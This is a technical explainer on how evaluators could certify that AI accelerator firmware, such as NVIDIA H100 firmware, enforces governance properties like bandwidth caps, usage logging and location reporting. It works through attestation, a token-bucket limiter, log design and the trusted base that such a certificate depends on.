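# Checking that AI chip firmware enforces a certified governance property

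## What a certified firmware hash claims

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. It also has a few small control processors, which start the chip, manage its memory and its links to other chips, and carry out instructions from the host, the computer that contains the accelerator. The software on these control processors is the firmware. The vendor writes it and usually ships it as a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes, without the source code.

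Several proposals for governing AI depend on whether accelerators in use limit the traffic between chips, count the computation they perform, or report their location. A governance property is a statement about a chip's behaviour on which a rule relies. If a vendor tells a regulator, or one party to a treaty tells another, that its chips have such a property, the other side needs a way to check without being able to read the firmware. One way is a property certificate. An evaluator, perhaps a testing laboratory or a government agency, examines one exact version of the firmware and signs a statement that this version has the property under listed assumptions. Each chip in use then has to show that it runs that version.

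Engineers identify a firmware version by its hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists for the company's GB200 switch systems, produces 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-384 hash. The hash therefore identifies the file but doesn't describe what it does, so nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the firmware limits bandwidth.

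The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and this digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that the vendor signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. In secure boot, the chip makes that check itself and refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. The signature does not show which of the vendor's many signed versions a given chip has loaded, so an outsider learns this through attestation. The chip hashes what it has loaded, signs the hashes with a key held in the silicon and sends the signed report to a verifier, which compares the hashes with a list of expected ones, called reference values.

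### How an H100 starts and reports its firmware

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, does all of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside account. It covers the chip's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews of this mode and keeps most of the code closed, so the researchers instrumented the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver (the host program that operates the GPU), intercepted the messages between driver and chip, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their account is a reconstruction, and they label a few of the connections in it as guesses.

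Three control processors matter here. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the firmware that starts after its own. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the whole chip and manages its resources, so a firmware limit on traffic between chips would most plausibly run there. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts data and commands from the customer's software, wipes memory and, according to the patents, produces the attestation report.

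An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's developer forum that the external root of trust boots first on boards that have one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. It is a separate controller made by Microchip. Both this controller and the FSP's boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon, authenticate the FSP's firmware.

The GSP's firmware comes in two pieces, a first-stage loader and a main program called the resource manager, and NVIDIA bundles both with its driver releases. The driver copies them into unprotected host memory and sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, hashes, public keys and signature. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and lets it run. The loader then sets aside memory on the GPU, copies the resource manager into it, checks that too, and points the processor at its first instruction. Because each stage checks the next before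 running it, the host can't substitute its own firmware, even though it supplies the files.

SEC2's startup is harder to trace because the handoff from the GSP happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not see it. NVIDIA has also been inconsistent about which processor handles attestation, naming the FSP in a 2023 talk and SEC2 in its patents. The researchers consider the difference immaterial because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is fair for a customer who wants privacy, but an evaluator who wants to certify a behaviour needs to know which processor's code produces it.

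For attestation, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses during manufacture. The chip mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware (a measurement is the hash of one component) to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The verifier is a program that, in NVIDIA's design, runs inside the customer's own protected virtual machine. It works through these steps:

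1. It collects five certificates that connect the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with a local copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate.
2. It requests the attestation report and checks its signature. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a further block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
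3. It uses those version identifiers to download NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifests, signed files that list the permitted hashes, and checks the signatures on these as well.
4. It compares the measurements in the report with the permitted values. After any mismatch it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU to work.

Every step of this procedure depends on NVIDIA, which made the chip and its key, issued the certificates, runs the revocation server, wrote the firmware and compiled the list of acceptable hashes.

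### From the hash to the purpose of the rule

If every measurement in an H100 report matches, a regulator knows that a genuine NVIDIA chip loaded firmware that NVIDIA released, in a configuration that NVIDIA permits. The match doesn't show whether the firmware works as intended. If one release contained a working bandwidth limit and a programmer accidentally broke it in the next, NVIDIA would sign both and publish manifests for both, and a chip running either would pass. The report also doesn't describe the rest of the chip's behaviour. An H100 in confidential-computing mode still exposes to its host 1,042 register fields with largely undocumented functions.

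Checking the firmware's identity is still necessary, because if an operator could load altered firmware unnoticed, the evaluator's findings about the original could not be tied to any particular chip. But the mechanism was designed for confidential computing, where the customer requests the report and the machine's operator is the suspected adversary. In governance, the operator or the customer is the party under the rule. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip and denial of service. Denial of service matters more in governance, because a customer who gets no report can take the work elsewhere, while a regulator can no longer monitor the chip.

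A property certificate has to add a chain of further claims to the hash. An invented routine, the example limiter, makes them concrete. It runs on the GSP. At short, fixed intervals it reads a hardware counter of the bytes that the chip has sent to other accelerators, and if the count has passed an allowance it closes the links until the next interval begins. A certificate that says "firmware with this hash enforces the bandwidth cap" then contains four claims:

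- Hash to code: the code that the evaluator studied is the code in the binary with this hash. If the evaluator read source code, someone has to demonstrate that this source produces exactly this binary, which is binary equivalence.
- Code to behaviour: on the real chip, the limiter does what its instructions suggest. The counter has to count every byte, the timer has to fire, and no other code may be able to rewrite the allowance or open the links again.
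- Behaviour to property: what the limiter does amounts to what the rule demands. The limiter acts only after the count has passed the allowance, so a few bytes too many always get through. Whether this breaks the cap depends on how the rule defines it.
- Property to purpose: a cap of this size serves the end for which the regulator wanted it, for instance to stop people from joining thousands of exported chips into one machine for training large models.

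The semantic gap is the difference between knowing which binary is running and knowing what it does. Attestation shows only which binary is running. The evaluator is responsible for checking the claims that connect the hash to the governance property, since they concern code and circuits that somebody can read, test or prove things about.

The claim about purpose can fail even if the limiter works perfectly on every chip, because developers may find ways to train with less traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distributed training methods and gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. Examining the firmware could not detect this kind of failure, so an evaluator who signs the certificate should not appear to guarantee that it won't happen. Whoever writes the rule is responsible for this claim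 and will have to revisit the limit as training methods change.

The vendor could make these claims itself. NVIDIA already signs every release and could also sign a statement of what the release does. That may be enough for a regulator with legal power over the vendor, since a false statement would carry penalties, but a foreign treaty partner has no such power. A vendor can also be honestly mistaken, as the programmer who broke the limit in the example above would have been in signing such a statement. An independent review report tied to the same hash at least adds a second check of the code.

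### The properties that people have proposed

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, collected 20 hardware mechanisms from the policy and engineering literature and rated how close each is to being used. This collection and the bills now before the US Congress show fairly well what a certificate might have to cover.

Usage logging could give regulators a way to check the computation figures that companies report about themselves. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also set reporting duties by the amount of computation. Both relied on self-reported figures, and Ansari finds that neither jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them. According to an analysis by RAND, a US policy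 research institute, that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. As a governance property, logging would mean that the chip counts all such work and that the operator cannot change the record.

An offline licence goes further and makes the chip stop. In a design by Petrie, each chip holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence signed by the licensing authority, and it checks the signature against a public key in its read-only memory. Because the chip does this check itself, it needs no permanent connection to the authority. A random number generated on the chip can prevent the operator from reusing an old licence. Ramiah and colleagues want such licences, along with fixed caps on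 computation and a registry of chips, for a "Global Compute Pause Button", their name for an international agreement able to halt AI training. They want these measures to help enforce a treaty in the periods between inspections.

Large training runs divide the work among many accelerators, which must constantly exchange results, so a bandwidth cap would slow a large cluster while leaving a single chip useful. The revoked executive order used networking as a marker of serious capability, requiring reports on computing clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. RAND's analysis suggests something close to a cap, in which logic added to the H100's existing counters, including those for NVLink traffic, would enforce maximum values set by a licence.

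Location reports have the most political support because they serve existing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but the restrictions include no way to tell where a chip ends up after sale. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

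How much a certificate would have to say about firmware depends on how the vendor implements the property, and Ansari distinguishes three designs for metering. Petrie's first design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. An evaluator of this design would mostly examine circuitry. A later design by Petrie and colleagues puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. They recommend open-source security designs for this processor, which would avoid much of the difficulty of evaluating closed code, but nobody has yet published how much passing all of the chip's traffic through it would slow the system. The third design reuses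 counters already on the chip. Ansari calls it the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. The property also depends most on the vendor's closed firmware in this design, so the semantic gap is widest.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Location was the first governance property to move towards required checks. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "Neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says that the tool, introduced in 2025, covers more than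 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days after the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang appeared at a Senate hearing where, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which the customer installs on the host, and a cloud service that receives the agent's data. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the data include power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the performance of links between chips, and each GPU's physical location. The software cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. NVIDIA has published the agent's code, so anyone can check what data it collects. Jacobs, writing while the tool was still optional, thought it unlikely to work against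 smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement removes that choice for one class of customer, but it does nothing about a smuggled server whose holder never installs the agent.

According to *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, the tool also confirms through NVIDIA's attestation service that a GPU runs approved firmware, using reference manifests tied to particular versions of the card's start-up firmware. This is the H100 procedure on a larger scale, and it identifies the firmware. The usage figures reach NVIDIA through software on a machine that the customer controls. An operator who wanted to falsify them would start with that machine, and a correct GPU firmware hash would not by itself reveal the tampering.

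The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would write location checks into law. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" enabling "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them, according to the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads this as letting the department choose one option from the list, and objects that operators can prepare for audits they expect. If that reading is right, the Act could take full effect without anyone having to examine firmware. If the department chose a firmware mechanism, "reliable verification" would depend on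 the whole chain of claims, beginning with whether the code that reports a chip's location reports the true one.

The bill was close to passing but not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach it to the final defence package. Eastland, relying on people familiar with the talks, writes that the text had changed little. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

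An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that tracking chips, as the bill would mandate, was untested and possibly infeasible. Tracking now looks more feasible. Newsroom America relays a report by *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, and NVIDIA's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, now runs on a large fleet. But the tool has been shown to collect locations only from customers who installed it willingly, not from smugglers. Ansari notes a similar gap in the evidence for software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use. These classifiers reach 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their workloads.

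For caps and licences the difficulty comes earlier, because evaluators may have no shipped enforcement logic to examine. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cited Barnett and colleagues, who found no functional prototype of an on-chip mechanism. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

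## Writing the property so that it can be checked

The claim "firmware with this hash enforces the bandwidth cap" is too vague for an evaluator to check. Two engineers could build quite different chips and both say they had followed it. One might limit NVLink to 10 GB/s but leave the connection to the host uncapped. The other might cap both connections, but only their average bandwidth over a day.

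Draft rules leave the same gaps. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security allow larger exports of chips with certified security features to some countries. Under the draft text, a chip can qualify by "significantly throttling performance (e.g., by revoking an operating license and bottlenecking interconnect bandwidth)", but the text doesn't specify a figure, link, direction or time period. Burga left these out on purpose, arguing that the bureau would struggle to write precise specifications in advance and should instead set the goal and let chip firms choose the means and prove that they work. That is a sensible way to write a rule that has to last, but an evaluator can't test or prove anything until someone supplies the details, and the natural place for them is the certificate.

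### What a cap has to specify

An H100 can send data to other accelerators directly over NVLink or through the host over PCIe, its general-purpose connection. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the capacities as 900 GB/s for NVLink and 128 GB/s for PCIe, so a cap of 10 GB/s on NVLink alone leaves open a route with more than twelve times the capped rate. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list this detour as one way to get around a limit. They expect the detour to slow training and suggest adding delay to PCIe to slow it further. Capping PCIe would also restrict the training data and saved copies of the model that travel over it.

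The property also needs to specify direction, since "10 GB/s" may mean what the chip sends, what it receives, or the sum. A worked example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) shows how much traffic each direction needs. Its design would group chips into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection between pods, so that a pod can answer users' requests but the pods cannot train a large model together. In the usual kind of large-scale training, pods exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's parameters should change. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart calculate that this takes about 131 GB/s each way (812 GB every 6.2 seconds). A pod that only answers requests has to move text, at most about 85 KB/s in and 17 KB/s out.

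They then allow for training methods that communicate far less, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They set the limit about a hundred times below that, at 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) each way. They call these numbers illustrative and would ideally set a separate limit for each direction, based on what the operator claims to be doing. An outgoing limit alone provides much of the protection, since a pod that cannot send its gradients cannot contribute to this kind of training, whatever it receives.

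The certificate also has to name the group of chips whose outside traffic is capped, because a limit for each chip is very different from a limit for each pod. If every chip in a pod of 128 may send 10 GB/s to the outside, the pod can send 1,280 GB/s, nearly ten times what ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B requires. One option that O'Gara and colleagues describe, and credit to Kulp, is a fixed set, in which each chip may connect at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. Another is an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it and accepts no more partners than its current limit allows. A fixed set is easier to write down, but operators of large clusters often have to replace failed chips, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to admit a replacement securely. Petrie and Aarne would have the operator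 declare in advance which chips will send data to which. An outside authority could approve the list and attach bandwidth or time limits, and the chips would encrypt their traffic so that only approved partners can read it.

The property also needs to list the chip states in which the cap holds. While a chip starts, recovers from an error or installs an update, its links may be working before the limiter is. The list should also include deliberate exceptions. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading the full Llama model into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days, so they would let a physical switch open the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The slow connection can carry 21.6 GB in 48 hours, whereas loading the model once takes about 812 GB. Nearly all of the pod's permitted traffic could therefore pass during the exception, and a certificate that gave only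 the cap of 1 megabit per second would not cover this traffic. The evaluator needs to know how long the fast connection may stay open, how much data may pass in which direction, and what prevents an operator from opening it more often than allowed.

Somebody will also want to change the limit later, if only because training methods change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers giving that power to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Giving it to the owner is useless if the cap is meant to bind the owner. The paper suggests that a chip accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it, with more signatures required for new firmware than for a change to a parameter file within a fixed range. If the limit is in a parameter file, somebody can raise it from 10 to 100 GB/s without changing the firmware hash.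 The certificate then has to include the names of the parties who can sign and either the hash of the parameter file or the permitted range. It also has to fix the approval rule, because under this scheme an update can change who approves later updates.

### Present, switched on, and impossible to switch off

A vendor can truthfully advertise a bandwidth cap even if every chip leaves the factory with the cap disabled, as long as the firmware contains the code for it. An evaluator can read the firmware to find out whether the cap exists, but whether it is on depends on a setting that can differ between chips and change over time. An attestation report can show that setting if the chip measures it along with the firmware.

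Attestation reports cannot show that the operator is unable to switch the cap off. An operator could disable the cap just after one report and restore it just before the next. To rule this out, the evaluator has to show that no command the operator can send, setting they can change or restart they can trigger will disable the cap. This is by far the most work, but a certificate should say "enforces" only if the evaluator has done it.

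For some rules, a regulator only needs to detect violations. Petrie and colleagues separate verifying a claim about what a chip did from having the chip refuse to break a rule, and treat the second as optional. Petrie and Aarne note that protected software environments on today's machines can produce credible records of what ran but cannot stop a developer from running something else. For rules that only need detection, the certificate can state that the limiter is on and that switching it off leaves a record the operator cannot remove. This property is weaker than enforcement, and the wording should make that clear.

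### The example limiter as a token bucket

The example limiter in its first form has a worse flaw than the few bytes that slip through: an operator can send one full allowance at the end of an interval and another at the start of the next, so that twice the allowance passes almost at once. From here on the limiter is a token bucket, a common method of limiting network traffic. It still runs on the GSP, but it now decides before the data leaves:

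- The bucket holds tokens, and each token permits one byte to leave the chip.
- Tokens flow in at a rate R of 10 GB/s until the bucket holds its maximum, B, of 1 GB. Any further tokens are lost.
- Before the chip sends a block of data over NVLink or PCIe, the limiter compares the block's size with the number of tokens. If there are enough, it subtracts the size and releases the block. Otherwise the block waits.

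The limiter counts everything that the chip sends over either connection to any destination, so it needs no list of approved partners. If a byte counts as sent when the limiter releases it, the most that can leave in any interval of t seconds is

Rt + B

because the bucket holds at most B tokens when the interval begins and gains at most Rt more before it ends. Showing that the actual code keeps to this bound in every case is a job for proof.

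Suppose the links have been idle and the bucket is full. The chip can send 1 GB at once and another 10 GB as tokens arrive over the next second, for a total of 11 GB. Over 100 seconds it can send 1,001 GB, an average of 10.01 GB/s, and the average approaches 10 GB/s over longer periods. Whether the limiter enforces "a cap of 10 GB/s" therefore depends on which rule that phrase means.

| Rule | R = 10 GB/s, B = 1 GB | R = 9 GB/s, B = 1 GB |
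|---|---|---|
| At most 1 GB in any tenth of a second | Broken: 2 GB can pass | Broken: 1.9 GB can pass |
| At most 10 GB in any second | Broken: 11 GB can pass | Met: 10 GB can pass |
| At most 36,000 GB in any hour | Broken by 1 GB | Met: 32,401 GB can pass |
| Long-run average of at most 10 GB/s | Met | Met |

Lowering the refill rate to 9 GB/s makes the limiter satisfy the one-second rule but reduces its sustained speed by a tenth. In general, a limiter with refill rate R and bucket size B satisfies a rule that allows C bytes in any window of W seconds only if RW + B is no more than C. A refill rate of 9.9 GB/s with a 0.1 GB bucket would also satisfy the one-second rule and reduce sustained speed by only 1 per cent, but the chip could then send much less in a burst.

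The repaired version meets the rule with no margin. If the chip's clock runs 1 per cent fast, tokens arrive at 9.09 GB/s and 10.09 GB can pass in a second. If a programmer reads "GB" as 2^30 bytes, as much software does, while the regulator meant 10^9, the limit becomes about 10.74 GB. The old method of checking a counter afterwards would add to the overshoot. If half of NVLink's 900 GB/s is outgoing capacity, a limiter that checked the counter once every millisecond could let another 0.45 GB through before it detected the excess. An engineer would set the rate somewhat below 9 GB/s to cover such errors, though the example keeps the round number.

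The property should also require the bucket to be empty whenever the limiter starts. If the bucket started full, each restart would allow another 1 GB, and an operator who found a way to restart the limiter ten times a second would gain 10 GB/s.

With these choices made, the certificate can state the cap in a form that an evaluator can check:

> A chip with firmware hash H and settings hash C sends at most 10 × 10^9 bytes over NVLink and PCIe combined in any one-second period, whenever that period begins. This limit holds from the moment the chip can first send data until it loses power. Only an update signed by the named parties can change the limit, and every such update changes H or C.

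A separate analysis is still needed to determine whether a cap of this size serves the regulator's purpose, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. The example's cap would probably fail that analysis, because it allows one chip 10 GB/s, which is 80,000 times the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a whole pod.

### What usage logging has to specify

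The hardest part of specifying "usage logging active" is deciding what counts as usage. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities that a chip could meter, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory and clock cycles. They cite Petrie's argument for metering clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track, less vulnerable to tampering and a good proxy for the number of operations in training. A log could also contain one record for each kernel, a program that the host launches on the accelerator.

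Regulators mostly want to know how much computation went into a model, and no single chip can answer that. Petrie and Aarne have a design for counting it across a cluster, in which each accelerator's guarantee processor does the bookkeeping:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again to clear stored data. Each guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
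2. Whenever an accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a count of operations for each.
3. The receiving processor adds any session that it has not seen before. For sessions that it already knows, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log with separate entries gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, it takes up only about 30 MB.

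An operator could still hide earlier work by bringing in its results as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor log the hash and size of such data, and an auditor would later either vouch for its origin or confirm that it had existed for some months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 by restarting would take at least 30 months. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the design may miss computation whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at generating training data. Whether a log is complete therefore depends on the definition of usage.

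Once the certificate defines the event, completeness means that the chip records every such event. If the chip writes the record after running a kernel, a well-timed power cut leaves work unrecorded. If it writes the record first, the log may include kernels that never ran, which is easier for a regulator to accept. The number of operations is unknown before the kernel runs, but Petrie and Aarne solve a similar problem for data that a chip sends while still computing. Their log includes an allowance for further operations, and the chip halts the transfer if the operations exceed the allowance.

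Each record needs a sequence number that continues across restarts and a time from a clock that the operator cannot reset, to show the order of records and reveal gaps. If each record also includes the hash of the previous one, a deletion in the middle of the log can be detected. The hashes do not reveal the removal of the latest records, so the chip also has to keep the latest sequence number somewhere that the operator cannot access.

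Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator might run 10 kernels a second and need 1 KB to describe each. At that rate, a gigabyte of protected storage would fill in about 28 hours. If the collector, the server that receives the records, is offline for longer than that, the chip has to overwrite old records, drop new ones or stop working. If it overwrites or drops records, an operator can cause records to be lost by unplugging a network cable and waiting. If it stops working, anyone who can cut the connection can stop a data centre. The certificate has to state which policy the vendor chose, because a regulator can't tell from "logging active" alone.

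### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements of this kind into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a particular moment, and the history up to that moment proves it. A single second in which a chip sent 10.1 GB is enough to show that it broke the cap. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. No finite history can prove a violation, since the required event may still come.

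The cap is a safety property, and a chip that never sends anything satisfies it. Customers will also want a liveness property ensuring that a waiting block eventually leaves. The example limiter guarantees this only if no block is larger than the bucket, because a 2 GB block would wait forever for tokens that a 1 GB bucket cannot hold.

Logging needs both. "Nobody can alter or delete a record" is a safety property, but a chip could keep a perfect log and never deliver it. "Every record eventually reaches the collector" is a liveness property, but by itself it would permit forged records. It also allows the vendor to answer any complaint about a missing record with "not yet", so in practice it needs a deadline. With a deadline a tester can catch a failure. The operator controls the network, however, so the chip cannot promise delivery by itself. What it can do is refuse further work when delivery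 fails. Petrie and colleagues use the same device for firmware updates, where the guarantee processor could block a chip that has not installed one for, say, three months. The property then becomes:

- Before it starts a kernel, the chip writes a numbered record to protected storage with an upper limit on the kernel's operations. It halts any kernel that exceeds the limit.
- No action by the operator alters or removes a record before the collector has signed a receipt for it.
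- While the chip can reach the collector, it delivers every record within one hour.
- If storage is full, or the oldest record without a receipt is more than 24 hours old, the chip starts no new kernels.

The times are examples. A regulator more worried about outages than evasion would lengthen the last one. Baker and colleagues expect built-in chip features such as activity logs to give the fullest view of how a chip is used, but they also find unsolved technical problems with these features, so an evaluator would probably see simpler logs than this one at first.

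### What each statement takes for granted

Both statements hold only under assumptions, and a certificate that leaves them out promises more than the evaluator has checked.

| Assumption | If it fails, the cap breaks because | If it fails, logging breaks because |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs the firmware and settings with the listed hashes | another version may contain no limiter | another version may write no records |
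| The circuits count correctly | blocks contain more bytes than the limiter subtracts | kernels do more work than the records show |
| The chip's clock is accurate within a stated margin | a fast clock refills the bucket too quickly | a slow clock stretches the 24 hours |
| No other code can write to the limiter's or the log's data | another routine can add tokens | another routine can edit records |
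| The listed paths are the only ones | data leaves by a third route | kernels start without passing the logging code |
| The signing keys stay secret | an outsider can sign a higher limit | an outsider can forge receipts |
| Attackers stay within a stated level of skill and money | somebody opens the chip and bypasses the limiter | somebody replaces the stored log |

For the last row, O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of attackers from Aarne. Attackers at the low end spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend a lot but still want to avoid it, and open attackers spend a lot and don't care who finds out. A domestic regulator can perhaps assume low-end attackers. Scher and Thiergart, who write about treaties, assume well-resourced states, and a certificate written for the domestic case gives little assurance against them.

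Statements about a whole cluster require more assumptions. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even if every certified chip keeps to its cap, a few compromised devices could act as bridges and carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Logs can also be incomplete, since an operator can report some chips and leave out others. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks. Even complete logs from every registered chip would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

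## Finding everything that can change the outcome

The cap holds only if no other code can write to the limiter's data and no byte can leave by a path that the certificate doesn't list. An evaluator has to check both conditions, because they depend on parts of the chip unrelated to limiting bandwidth. The enforcement logic, meaning the code and circuits that make the property hold, may be small. The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the property to hold, and it is usually much larger. For the example limiter, the trusted base includes the code that starts the GSP, the clock that refills the bucket, and any routine with permission to overwrite the token count, even one written for another purpose.

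### Drawing up the list

The evaluator starts from the sentence in the certificate and works backwards:

1. Find every way in which the regulated event can happen. For a cap, that means every route by which a byte can leave the chip. For a log, it means every way to start a kernel.
2. For each route, find the code or circuit that decides whether the event goes ahead, and write down every value it reads, such as a counter, the clock, the limit or an on/off setting.
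3. Find everything that can change that code or those values. Candidates include other processors and their firmware, registers (small storage cells that control the hardware), fuses that the manufacturer blows to store a value permanently, settings stored elsewhere on the circuit board, and engines that copy data between memories without a processor's help.
4. Add these to the list and look for whatever can change them in turn. Stop when a round adds nothing new.
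5. Go through the list again for each state the chip can be in, including start-up, reset, error recovery, updating and debugging.
6. Beside each entry, note who can change it, whether the attestation report measures it, and whether the verifier has a reference value to compare with the measurement.

The evaluator removes an entry from the list only after showing that it cannot affect the outcome, so a register that nobody outside the vendor understands stays on the list.

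On NVIDIA chips, a good deal of firmware can change the outcome. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page describes the control processors in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the one before the H100's. These processors run code at several privilege levels. Code at the highest level, "heavy secure", can reach almost everything on the chip, while the GSP's main program runs at a lower level. A limiter in the main program would therefore depend on every piece of heavy-secure code, whichever processor runs it. The documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page describes one such piece, which comes from a ROM on the card. After a reset, it runs on the GSP and verifies firmware before loading it onto other controllers, including the one that manages power.

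During start-up on Ampere, the GSP also pauses its main program to run heavy-secure code that loads SEC2's firmware, then resumes it. A limiter in the main program would not be running during the pause, so the evaluator would have to show that the links were closed then.

The list of processors has to be redone for each generation of chips. On the H100 the FSP checks the GSP's firmware, and Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that, from the next generation (Blackwell) onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP. It is also hard to know when the list is complete. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores, far more than the three security and control processors in published accounts of the H100's boot process.

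### What the attestation report leaves out

A matching hash gives a regulator no information about anything the chip doesn't measure. For the ConnectX-8, a network card rather than a GPU, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* clearly lists what each record in the attestation report covers and whether the company supplies a reference value for it.

The newest format uses 20 records. They include hashes of the firmware and separate hashes of the settings chosen by NVIDIA and by equipment makers. Three records have no reference value: the hash of the "instance-based hardware configuration", the lowest firmware versions that the card will accept, and the details of any debug token. The first one's name suggests that its value differs from card to card, which would explain why NVIDIA can't publish one expected hash. An evaluator who relies on such a record could write down its value while inspecting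 the card, and the verifier could then check for changes. This would reveal later tampering but would not show that the original configuration was correct.

Debug modes let engineers look inside a faulty device, for instance by loading test firmware, and vendors commonly require a signed token to unlock them. Depending on what the token permits, its holder might be able to stop a limiter without changing the certified firmware. One ConnectX-8 record shows whether anyone has applied a token since the last reset and whether one is in use now. These bits are all zero in the reference value, so a verifier that compares them will reject a card if either is true. It may still accept a card if somebody used a token to change a lasting setting and then reset the card, so the evaluator has to list everything that a token holder can change permanently. In an older version of the report format, 1.1.0,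 the same record was a reserved field with every bit set, which gave no information about tokens. A certificate that relies on the debug record therefore has to name the report format version as well as the firmware.

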